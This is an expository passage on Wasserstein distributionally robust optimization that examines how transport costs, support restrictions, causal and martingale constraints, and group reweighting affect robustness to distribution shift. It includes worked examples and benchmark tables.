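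Here $v_{ij}$ is the speed of the flow along a link, and $m_{ij}$ is the mass at the case the flow leaves. A given flow needs less speed, and therefore less energy, when more mass is available. The energy a move needs depends on where the rest of the mass is, so a fixed transport cost for each pair of points can't reproduce this distance.

The training algorithm alternates between two steps. With the model fixed, mass flows from case i to a neighbor j with a higher loss at the rate

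$$a_{ij}\,p_i\,\big[(\ell_j-\ell_i)+\tau(\log p_i-\log p_j)\big],$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the strength of the link and τ is a small number that discourages piling all the mass onto a few cases. After a set number of short time steps, the algorithm updates the model on the reweighted data. The number of time steps takes the place of the radius.

For example, suppose cases A, B and C form a chain with losses of 1, 2 and 5, equal weights and links of strength 1. Ignoring τ, a time step of 0.1 moves 0.033 of weight from A to B and 0.1 from B to C, so the new weights are 0.30, 0.27 and 0.43. A's weight can reach C only through B. An isolated mislabeled case therefore draws weight mainly from its neighborhood, whereas in a Kullback–Leibler ball it can draw weight directly from the whole dataset.

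Because mass stays on training cases, this method reweights the data and never creates new inputs. Mass that moves to a case takes on that case's label, whereas in a feature-only ball it keeps its original label. The method is therefore closer to subpopulation shift than most transport methods are. Liu and colleagues prove that the method becomes a form of Kullback–Leibler robustness if it links every pair of cases and drops the limit on distance.

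They tested it on data in which one input has a misleading relation to the label. In the regression test, this relation is positive for 95% of the 10,000 training cases and negative for the rest. The table's second column shows the error on the positive cases, and the third shows the error on new cases with an even stronger negative relation. The two classification tests also reverse the relation between training and testing. One has 300 inputs generated from 10 underlying variables, and the other uses digits whose color is related to the label.

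| Method | Regression error, majority | Regression error, reversed relation | Accuracy, 300 inputs | Accuracy, colored digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.339 | 0.888 | 15.3% | 11.6% |
| Wasserstein | 0.339 | 0.890 | 15.9% | 33.5% |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.370 | 0.724 | 34.0% | 28.7% |
| χ² | 0.411 | 0.755 | 64.4% | 42.0% |
| Geometric Wasserstein | 0.493 | 0.496 | 76.7% | 69.6% |

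The geometric method reduces accuracy on the majority and makes the regression errors almost equal. It is also less sensitive to wrong labels. With 20 corrupted training labels in the regression test, its error under the reversed relation rose from 0.496 to 0.550, while the Kullback–Leibler error rose from 0.724 to 0.861.

The comparison with standard Wasserstein robustness is less informative. In the regression test, the Wasserstein model is almost identical to the ordinary regression model, so its effective radius was probably very small. The simulated tests also favor the new method, because the training data already contain a minority with the reversed relation, which the method can find by reweighting.

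The results also depend on the graph. The regression error under the reversed relation stays near 0.5 with 5 or 20 neighbors but rises to 0.683 with 100, because links then join the two groups and the algorithm can no longer distinguish them.

### Adding inputs without labels

A bank has more inputs than labels, since nobody knows whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Blanchet and Kang (2017), in *Semi-supervised Learning Based on Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use these unlabeled cases to restrict where probability mass may move. The support contains the labeled cases plus two copies of every unlabeled case, one with each label, so 100 labeled and 1,000 unlabeled applicants give 2,100 points. The inner search in the dual formula runs over these points instead of the whole input space.

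They smooth the maximum, as in the method that learns a cost from labels. Here the smooth version exceeds the maximum by at most the smoothing parameter ε times the logarithm of the length of the list. With 2,100 points and ε = 0.01, the difference is at most 0.08.

This restriction keeps the inputs realistic, but not necessarily their labels. If labels are held fixed, a defaulter's mass can still move to inputs where almost everyone repays. The restriction also applies only to where a move ends, so the ground cost can still measure straight-line distance through empty space. Blanchet and Kang suggest that a graph of the data could inform the cost, making it high for moves that take mass away from the surface the graph traces.

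### Causal structure

Sometimes the modeler knows why certain combinations of values don't occur. Suppose income $X_1$ affects debt $X_2$ through the equation $X_2=2X_1+\text{noise}$. If someone's income rises by 1 and the noise stays the same, their debt rises by 2. A structural causal model has one such equation for each variable, which gives the variable's value in terms of its direct causes and its own noise term.

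In *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport*, Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi measure the cost of a move by how much it changes the noise terms. In the example, these are $U_1=X_1$ and $U_2=X_2-2X_1$. The displacement (1, 2) changes them by (1, 0), so with a Euclidean cost on the noise terms it has length 1. The displacement (1, 0), which raises income without the debt that usually follows, changes them by (1, −2) and has length √5.

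For linear equations, this is a Mahalanobis cost, here with

$$\Lambda=\begin{pmatrix}5&-2\\-2&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \|w\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}=\sqrt{(w_1+2w_2)^2+w_2^2}.$$

The term $w_1+2w_2$ is the total effect of income on the prediction, including the part that passes through debt. With weights of (2, −1), the direct effect and the effect through debt cancel, so the penalty is only 1. With weights of (1, 1), the two effects add up, and the penalty is 3.16. Under a Euclidean cost on the inputs, the order reverses, and the penalties are 2.24 and 1.41 respectively.

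The method uses a pairwise cost and also restricts the transport plan. Earlier work proposed weaker restrictions, and the table compares the restrictions when income affects both debt and rent.

| Transport | Restriction on the plan | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None beyond the budget | Income can change in response to later debt |
| Adapted | Changes to a variable may depend only on its own original value and those of earlier variables | Income can't change in response to later debt |
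| Graph-causal | Each variable's changes may depend on other variables only through its direct causes | Changes in rent can depend on income but not on debt |
| Structural causal | The equations stay fixed, and each noise term changes independently | Debt still rises by 2 for each unit of income |

At the same radius, each ambiguity set lies inside the one above it. A tighter restriction permits fewer transport plans, so the minimum transport cost can't decrease and no new distributions come within the radius.

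Requiring the noise terms to be independent is a strong restriction. Suppose the noise terms for income and debt each equal +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally likely. The adversary can make them always take opposite signs by moving half the mass a distance of 2. Under the pairwise cost alone, the order-1 Wasserstein ball of radius 1 includes the resulting distribution, but the structural causal set excludes it at every radius. A recession that lowers incomes and raises borrowing in the same households would cause this kind of dependence.

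The restriction can reduce the radius needed to contain the true distribution. If the equations are correct, the modeler can estimate each noise distribution separately and combine the estimates. With one-dimensional noise terms and order 1, the required radius then shrinks roughly like $N^{-1/2}$ instead of $N^{-1/d}$ for N cases and d inputs. With 10,000 cases and 10 inputs, these rates are 0.01 and 0.40, ignoring constants.

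There is little evidence so far on how well the method works for prediction. Ehyaei and colleagues simulated linearly related age and education variables and compared worst-case expectations over the graph-causal and structural causal sets. At a radius of 0.4, the graph-causal value was 29.6% higher than the structural causal value for the squared difference of the two variables, but only 1.9% higher for their squared sum. These values are approximate because they come from thousands of generated distributions, and no one trained a model on those distributions. The method also lacks a dual formula for training, which the researchers leave to future work.

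### Spreading without drifting

A plan constraint can also explain ridge regression, whose squared penalty the ordinary Wasserstein formulas don't produce. Li, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Tikhonov Regularization is Optimal Transport Robust under Martingale Constraints*, require each case's mass to keep its original average position:

$$E_\pi[X'\mid X]=X .$$

A martingale constraint lets the adversary spread a case over several values, but their average must equal the original value. This suits measurement errors that average out to zero, as in the earlier example of recorded incomes.

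For squared loss, moving a case with error r by Δ gives a new squared error of $r^2+2r\,w^\top\Delta+(w^\top\Delta)^2$. The middle term averages to zero because Δ does. The adversary can only increase the last term, and with an order-2 Mahalanobis cost and frozen labels, the worst-case loss is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r_i^2+\rho^2\,\|w\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}^2 .$$

This is Tikhonov regularization, the general form of ridge regression. Without the constraint, the worst-case loss has the extra term $2\rho\,\|w\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}\,\mathrm{RMSE}$. In the earlier example, with errors of 7, −7, 1 and −1, a dual norm of 2 and ρ = 0.5, the constraint lowers the worst-case loss from 36 to 26.

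The loss was also 26 when all four cases drifted half a unit in the same direction, although the martingale set excludes that drift. The losses match because the middle term also cancels across cases under a common drift if the model's errors average zero, as they do in least squares with an unpenalized intercept. In that case, the ridge objective is an upper bound on the loss under any common drift within the radius.

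Li and colleagues also relax the constraint by letting each case's average position move by up to η. For η no larger than ρ, this adds $2\eta\,\|w\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}$ times the average absolute error to the ridge objective. In the example, η = 0.2 gives a worst-case loss of 29.2. The longest move in the unconstrained worst case is 0.7, so at η = 0.7 the constraint has no effect and the loss is 36 again.

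On three regression datasets, the relaxed version did better than ridge regression and least squares against strong attacks on the test inputs. The neural network experiments are a weaker test of the martingale idea, because their algorithm sets the penalty λ high enough that the adversary gains nothing by splitting a case's mass. The limit on the average move then becomes a limit on the move itself, which an infinite transport cost on longer moves could also impose. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with this algorithm were more accurate than those from ordinary Wasserstein training, by 1.5 percentage points without an attack and 0.2 points under the strongest attack.

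### When the excluded data turn up

All these restrictions can exclude shifts that do happen, and a larger radius doesn't restore them. In the arch example, the bank's data contain no middle-aged applicants with very low incomes. Such people exist, but the bank may never have lent to them, and a recession could lead many of them to apply. Unlabeled cases help only if they come from a wider population than the labeled ones. A list of job types can also become outdated when a new kind of work appears.

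A graph can exclude shifts between groups as well as new inputs. If the nearest-neighbor links leave two regions' applicants in disconnected parts of the graph, no probability mass can move between them, so the model is not protected against a change in the regions' shares. Using more neighbors would connect the parts, but using too many would add the shortcuts that made the method fail with 100 neighbors.

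Causal restrictions can exclude a real shift even when the graph is correct, if the equations change. Suppose easier credit makes debt rise by 3 instead of 2 for each unit of income. Under the old equations, the noise term for debt now depends on income, so the structural causal set excludes the new population at every radius. With the pairwise cost alone, an order-2 radius of 1 covers the change if income has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Ehyaei and colleagues prove that small errors in the estimated equations have little effect on a relaxed version of their distance, but their result doesn't cover a missing cause or an equation that changes after training.

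An infinite transport cost is safest for values that are impossible by definition, such as a fractional job type. For combinations that are merely absent from the data, a high finite cost keeps some protection in case they occur. The relaxed causal distance similarly penalizes transport plans that break the causal structure instead of forbidding them.

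## What happens when the cost does not match the real shifts?

A modeler can test a transport cost before training by using an example of the shift the model should withstand, such as samples from two different years or a rule for altering the training data. The modeler calculates how far this shift moves the training data under the cost, sets the radius to cover it, and lists the other shifts that radius allows. If the list includes harmful shifts that nobody expects, the cost is a poor fit, even though the radius covers the expected shift.

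*Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* describes a case where such a test might have helped. A large American e-commerce company used a model to predict which customers would leave. A few months later, it found that the model did much worse on customers who had joined after a marketing campaign, which had changed the mix of customers. The company couldn't measure the model's errors on these customers until it knew who had left, but it presumably had some of their inputs earlier. Computing the transport cost of the change in inputs would have shown whether a given radius covered that part of the shift, but not whether the relation between inputs and leaving had also changed.

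Two samples from the same population are some distance apart, and this distance can be large when there are many input variables. A useful baseline is the distance between two random samples of the same sizes from the training data. If the new customers are no further from the training data than this baseline, the measured distance is mostly sampling error.

### One feature that shifts and one that doesn't

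Suppose a model can use a stable feature and an unstable one, and the unstable feature rises by 2 in every case after training, while labels stay fixed. Every case then moves by the same displacement Δ = (0, 2), so the Wasserstein distance of any order is ‖Δ‖. The table gives this distance under three Mahalanobis costs. The last two columns give the penalty ρ‖w‖$_*$ on a model with a weight of 1 on one feature and 0 on the other.

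| Λ | Length of the expected shift | Radius | Penalty, stable feature | Penalty, unstable feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| diag(100, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| diag(1, 100) | 20 | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| diag(1, 100), radius kept at 2 | 20 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |

Each penalty is also the most that everyone's value of that feature can shift within the radius. At a radius of 2, the Euclidean cost therefore covers the expected shift in the unstable feature but also allows an equally large shift in the stable one. With Λ = diag(100, 1), the same radius allows the stable feature to shift by only 0.2. The reversed matrix, diag(1, 100), needs a radius of 20 to cover the expected shift, which also lets the stable feature shift by 20. If the modeler keeps the radius at 2, the unstable feature can shift by only 0.2, so the set excludes the expected shift.

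Suppose two models have the same training loss, but one has a weight of 1 on the stable feature and the other has a weight of 1 on the unstable feature. The real shift leaves the first model's predictions unchanged but can raise the second model's absolute error by up to 2. Robust training selects the first model under diag(100, 1) and ranks them equally under the Euclidean cost. Under the reversed matrix, it selects the second model at both radii. At radius 20 the set contains the expected shift, but a much larger, unexpected shift in the stable feature dominates the penalty. So a larger radius can bring a shift inside the set without improving the choice of model, and a badly chosen cost can be worse than no penalty.

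The same reasoning applies to any norm. If the radius covers a common displacement Δ, the definition of the dual norm gives

$$\rho\,\|w\|_* \;\ge\; \|\Delta\|\,\|w\|_* \;\ge\; |w^\top\Delta| .$$

The right-hand side measures how much the expected shift changes the model's predictions. Any penalty beyond that protects against other shifts. For the model that uses only the stable feature, the right-hand side is zero, so the whole penalty, whether it is 2, 0.2 or 20, protects against shifts the modeler wasn't trying to cover.

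The list of other shifts needs to include only those that raise the loss. *Distributionally Robust Optimization using Cost-Aware Ambiguity Sets* (Schuurmans and Patrinos, 2023) gives an example in which a larger set has the same worst-case loss as the ball inside it, because none of the extra distributions has a higher loss than the worst one in the ball.

### Changes in group sizes

A distance-based cost suits subpopulation shift badly, as with the two clusters of loan applicants, and a higher order makes the problem worse. If a share $a$ of the mass moves a distance $D$ and the rest stays put, the order-$p$ Wasserstein distance is at most $a^{1/p}D$, with equality when the groups are tight clusters. For such clusters, moving 10% of the mass a distance of 20 gives an order-1 distance of 2, the same as moving every case by 2 in the same direction. At order 2, the first shift gives √(0.1 ×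 400) ≈ 6.3, while the second still gives 2.

By the same formula, a radius of $\rho$ lets at most $(\rho/D)^p$ of the mass cross a gap of $D$. With a gap of 20 and a radius of 2, this is 10% at order 1 and 1% at order 2. With a radius of 0.1, which is more typical of a model tuned for accuracy on its own population, the limits are 0.5% and 0.0025%. For an order-2 Euclidean ball to cover the 10% change, its radius must be 6.3, and the ball then also covers a shift of every point by 6.3 in any one feature.

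Training against a set that contains the change in group sizes may still not prepare the model for it. Suppose a minority group makes up 10% of the cases and has the same mix of labels as the majority. One linear model has an average loss of 1 in both groups. Another has an average loss of 0.9 in the majority and 1.9 in the minority, so its overall average is also 1. If the two weight vectors have the same dual norm, the order-1 formula gives both models the same worst-case loss at every radius. But when the minority's share doubles to 20%, the first model's loss stays at 1 and the second's rises to 1.1. The norm penalty doesn't reflect this difference because it doesn't depend on which group has the larger errors.

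### Pricing reweighting and displacement together

One remedy is to let the adversary change the weight of a case as well as its position, and to charge for both. Blanchet, Kuhn and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory*, do this by treating each data point as a pair (z, w), where w is its weight and starts at 1. Transport then takes place between pairs. A simple cost of this kind is

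$$c\big((z,1),(z',w)\big)=w\,\|z-z'\|+\theta\,(w-1)^2 ,$$

where the average weight must remain 1 and the loss counts each case in proportion to its new weight. The number θ converts reweighting into units of distance, as κ does for label changes.

In the example with a gap of 20, doubling the minority's share gives its cases a weight of 2 and the others a weight of 8/9. The average of (w − 1)² is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (1/9)² ≈ 0.11. With θ = 5, the total cost is 0.56, however far apart the groups are. A radius of 0.6 therefore covers this change, whereas the order-1 distance needed a radius of 2. The radius of 0.6 admits a common shift of at most 0.6.

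The constraint on the weights determines whether mass can move between cases. If only the overall average weight must be 1, it can. Blanchet and colleagues also allow a stricter version, in which the weights must average 1 for each original case separately. Each case then keeps its total weight, so reweighting between cases is impossible.

The formula for the cost of changing weights also matters. Suppose there are 1,000 cases and the adversary moves an extra 10% of the total weight onto one of them, perhaps a case with a wrong label. That case's weight w rises from 1 to 101, and the average of (w − 1)² over all cases is about 10, or 90 times the figure for doubling the minority. If the modeler uses total variation, the average of ½|w − 1|, both changes have a cost of 0.1, because total variation adds no extra penalty for concentrating weight on a few cases. A modeler who expects group sizes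 to change and suspects some bad records is therefore better off with the squared cost.

If the data include each case's group, the modeler can define the transport cost directly in terms of groups. *TPO* uses a total variation cost for moves between groups. Under this cost, a radius of 0.1 lets up to 10% of the probability mass change groups, and weight can't concentrate on single cases within a group.

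*TPO* also sets separate radii for changes in group shares, prompts and preference labels. With a single shared radius, an adversary could use a budget large enough for a change in group shares entirely on label flips. Separate radii prevent this, but they let the adversary use all three in full at once, which may make the method more cautious than necessary. When the radii for prompts and labels are zero, only the group shares can change. The error bound in the method's convergence guarantee is roughly inversely proportional to the fourth root of the smallest group's size, so it is about three times as large when that group has 100 cases instead of 10,000.

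A group cost protects only against changes in groups that somebody recorded. Case weights don't need group labels, but they also let the adversary raise the weight of cases that have nothing in common except a high loss.

### Which shifts occur in tabular data?

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) provides the most detailed evidence on real shifts. It compares 22 algorithms, with 200 configurations each, on five tabular datasets from the US Census and traffic records. The models were trained in one place or period to predict outcomes in another.

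To find the cause of a loss of accuracy, the study decomposed the drop by comparing the two populations on inputs common in both. If the model does worse on these shared inputs, the relation between inputs and labels must have changed. The part of the drop that comes from moving to less familiar inputs counts as covariate shift. The table shows the study's seven main settings. The last column gives R² for a line that predicts a configuration's accuracy in the new population from its accuracy in the original one.

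| Setting | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to conditional shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health coverage, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health coverage, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
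| Income, younger to older Californians (constructed) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues chose these settings to show a wide range of conditional shifts, so the table isn't a random sample. They also looked at 169 pairs of populations where performance dropped by more than 8 points. Conditional shift accounted for over half of the drop in 87.2% of these pairs (the paper's introduction says 80%). Because this count includes only large drops, it leaves out changes in the inputs that did little harm. It therefore measures which shifts hurt these models, not which shifts are most common.

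They suspect that missing features cause this. Local economic conditions, for example, affect income but don't appear in the data. They expect such shifts to be rarer for images and text, where the input usually contains most of what a person needs to assign the label. This is a reason to freeze labels for photographs, and a reason not to for many tabular problems. If fewer people in Puerto Rico than in California earn more than $50,000, a feature-only cost puts the first shift in the table infinitely far from the training data. The same may be true of the constructed shift, since age and income are related.

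The low R² values also matter for tuning the transport cost. Cross-validation on the training population chooses the matrix or label cost that predicts best on that population. For the accident data, accuracy in California explained only about 4% of the variation in accuracy in Oregon, so cross-validation in California would give almost no information about which setting to use in Oregon. Liu and colleagues find that even a small validation sample from the new population helps a great deal.

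A small labeled sample from the new population can also show where a label cost should be low. In a case study on income, Liu and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which population an input came from and used its probabilities to reweight both samples toward shared inputs. They then fitted a separate income model to each reweighted sample, and a shallow decision tree to the difference between the two models' predictions. For California and Puerto Rico, the tree identified college-educated people in business and education jobs. A modeler could give those cases a lower $\kappa_i$, although training directly on the new labels may be more useful.

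### Have robust methods done better than ordinary training?

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, a later version of the same work by Liu and colleagues (last revised in November 2024), covers 60,000 configurations. They report that robust methods performed no better overall than ordinary methods, and that their performance varied a lot between types of shift. The choice of model class, such as boosted decision trees, and how it was tuned mattered more than the ambiguity set or its radius.

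These results are strong evidence against expecting robust optimization to improve tabular models by default, but weaker evidence about transport costs. The distributionally robust method in the 2023 paper's chart of typical algorithms uses a χ² set, which can only reweight the training cases. A conditional shift caused by a missing feature may produce combinations of inputs and labels that are rare or absent in the training data, and reweighting handles those badly. The results don't show whether a Wasserstein set with a well-chosen label cost would do better.

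*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) also suggests that better accuracy on the original population is likely to carry over to new ones, and that robustness to label shift may narrow the remaining gap. A feature-only transport cost can't provide robustness to label shift.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) directly compares Wasserstein and ordinary training. One experiment uses a quadratic loss and raises the probability of a shift in the test data from 0 to 25%.

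| Shift probability | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, Wasserstein training | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.088 | 0.973 | 9.7% |
| 5% | 1.117 | 1.009 | 8.4% |
| 10% | 1.149 | 1.068 | 5.5% |
| 15% | 1.197 | 1.116 | 5.5% |
| 20% | 1.237 | 1.148 | 6.0% |
| 25% | 1.290 | 1.217 | 4.8% |

The Wasserstein model has lower loss than ordinary training in every row, but its advantage is largest when there is no shift. Its loss rises by 0.244 from the first row to the last, compared with 0.202 for ordinary training. On a perturbed test set with no shift, the improvement was 10.1%, almost the same as on the standard test set. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from better regularization, and the model did not resist the constructed shift especially well. The improvements have standard deviations of about 3 percentage points, so small differences between rows may be noise.

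### Is the cost at fault?

When a robust model does badly after deployment, the cost is only one possible reason. Another is that the solver failed to find the worst case, and this is the easiest reason to check. The modeler can build a distribution inside the radius by hand, for instance by moving every case by the expected shift, and calculate the model's average loss on it. That loss is a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, so if it is higher than the worst-case loss the solver reports, the solver missed the worst case. The smoothed algorithms for learned costs could fail in this way.

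If the solver passes its check, the modeler can compute the Wasserstein distance of the shift that occurred. Suppose the distance is 2.4 and the radius was 2. A slightly larger radius would have covered the shift, and if the larger set contains nothing much more harmful than the original set did, the problem was that the radius was too small. An infinite distance suggests a problem with the transport cost. So does a distance of 20 when unlikely and more harmful shifts have a distance of 2, as with the reversed matrix, because any radius large enough to cover the real shift also covers those shifts, and they will determine the worst case.

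It is also possible that no robust model could have done well. Liu and colleagues define relative regret as the source-trained model's loss on the new population, divided by the lowest loss any model of the same class achieves there, minus one. If the bank's model is wrong about 30% of new applicants and the best model in its class is wrong about 20%, the relative regret is 0.5. If the best model is also wrong about 30%, the relative regret is zero. Changing the transport cost can't help in that case, because the inputs don't contain enough information about the new labels.

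Liu and colleagues trained models on the largest demographic group and tested them on the smallest, and found that relative regret was small on five familiar benchmarks, including Adult and COMPAS. A robust method has little to gain on such data, so we can learn little about its transport cost from a poor result there. Positive regret doesn't guarantee that robustness would help, because when the relation between inputs and labels changes, a model may have to do worse on the old population to do well on the new one.

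Because the model class matters so much, comparing a robust linear model with ordinary boosted trees doesn't isolate the effect of the cost. A fairer test is to train the same model with two different costs, choosing each radius so that each uncertainty set is just large enough to include the expected shift.

### Reading the worst-case examples

The transport plan shows where the adversary sends each case, so a modeler can check a cost by reading examples. Blanchet and colleagues count this among the advantages of optimal transport. With their combined cost, the plan also shows each case's new weight. *DRO* (2025), a Python library for distributionally robust models, includes a diagnostic that generates the worst-case distribution for a fitted model.

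The examples below use a model with a weight of 1 on both the stable and the unstable feature. Under a Mahalanobis cost, the most damaging direction is $\Lambda^{-1}w$, and the examples assume that every case moves the full radius in that direction or its opposite.

| Λ | Radius | Change in stable feature | Change in unstable feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| diag(100, 1) | 2 | 0.02 | 1.99 |
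| diag(1, 100) | 20 | 19.9 | 0.2 |

All three sets contain the expected shift of (0, 2), but only the second produces examples that resemble it. In the third, the stable feature changes by almost 20 while the unstable one hardly changes, which anyone who knows the data would immediately recognize as wrong.

For real data, it helps to sort the cases by how far they moved and read the most extreme ones. A fractional job type points to a missing restriction on the support. An applicant thousands of standard deviations from the rest suggests that the order is too low or that the inputs need limits. If people relabel the altered cases and disagree with the original labels, the cost allows changes that aren't harmless. It also helps to check how much of the budget goes to each feature, because a feature that takes nearly all of it may have the wrong units.

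The examples a solver returns can be misleading. With the absolute error at order 1, many small moves can increase the loss as much as one very long move, so the solver may return sensible examples from a set that also contains absurd ones. A gradient search may also produce mild examples only because it stopped after a few steps.

The examples also depend on the model. After training with diag(100, 1), the model may put no weight on the unstable feature. Changing that feature then doesn't affect the loss, so the examples show only tiny changes in the stable feature. Someone who sees only these examples might conclude that the set omits the expected shift. Generating examples for an ordinary model under the same cost avoids this mistake.

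Odd examples can come from the loss instead of the cost. Liang (2022), in *Blessings and Curses of Covariate Shifts*, studies an adversary that moves only the inputs, with new labels drawn from the true relation, under a squared Euclidean cost. In regression with true weights w* and noise of variance 1, the expected squared error at x is

$$1+\big((w-w^*)^\top x\big)^2 ,$$

and its gradient points along w − w*, the model's own error. If the true weights are (1, 1) and the model has learned (1, 0), a case with a small nonzero second input moves along that input only, faster and faster. Labels collected at the new location quickly reveal the missing weight. In classification with the logistic loss, Liang proves that the inputs instead drift toward the region where new labels are least useful for learning the true model. The transport cost is the same in both problems. These are idealized linear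 models, but the result is a reason for caution about labeling worst-case examples as a way to improve a classifier.

### Does a small ball have to contain the shift?

Many people who use Wasserstein robustness would object that this requirement is too strict. They choose a small radius by cross-validation, treat the result as regularization, and never claim that the ball contains the deployment population. The objection has good support. In the 2025 regression experiment, Wasserstein training did best when the distribution did not shift.

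A small radius may not even contain the population that produced the data. Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* that when there are many inputs, the standard radius for this purpose shrinks very slowly as the sample size grows.

A guarantee about the loss also doesn't require the set to contain the true distribution in the way a ball does. Schuurmans and Patrinos use part of the data to find a good decision and the rest to calculate an upper confidence limit on its average loss. Their set contains every distribution under which that decision's expected loss is below the limit. With 100 cases for the second step, losses between 0 and 1, and 95% confidence, the limit from a standard inequality is 0.12 above the observed average. The calculation assumes that future cases come from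 the same population, so it covers sampling error but not distribution shift.

Fang and colleagues drop the distance between cases, so they don't have to choose a ground metric. Their set contains the distributions under which no permitted decision's expected loss rises by more than ε, with a cap on the size of the data. However, this set doesn't distinguish likely shifts from unlikely ones. In the two-feature example, if the permitted models include a weight of 1 on either feature, a shift of 2 in either one can raise the absolute error by up to 2. An ε large enough to allow this shift in the unstable feature therefore also allows it in the stable one.

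The cost matters just as much when the ball is treated as regularization, because the cost still sets the penalty. At a radius of 0.1, diag(100, 1) penalizes a unit weight on the stable feature by 0.01 and on the unstable feature by 0.1. The reversed matrix swaps these numbers. The ratio is ten to one at any radius, so regularizing with the wrong matrix still pushes the model toward the unstable feature, though less strongly when the radius is small.

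What the user of a small ball has to give up is the claim to have trained the model against the shift. A weaker statement remains available. If the loss has Lipschitz constant G, then for a linear model with frozen labels and any distribution Q,

$$E_Q[\ell(w;Z)]\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(w;z_i)+G\,\|w\|_*\,W_1(P_n,Q) .$$

The inequality holds whatever radius the modeler used in training. Suppose a model trained at ρ = 0.1 has G = 1, a training loss of 1 and a dual norm of 0.8. Its worst-case loss within the ball is at most 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 1.08, and its loss under a shift at distance 2 is at most 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6. The second bound is valid, but the modeler trained the weights for radius 0.1 and did not choose them to make this bound small. If the distance to Q is infinite, as it is when the label frequencies change, the inequality gives no bound.
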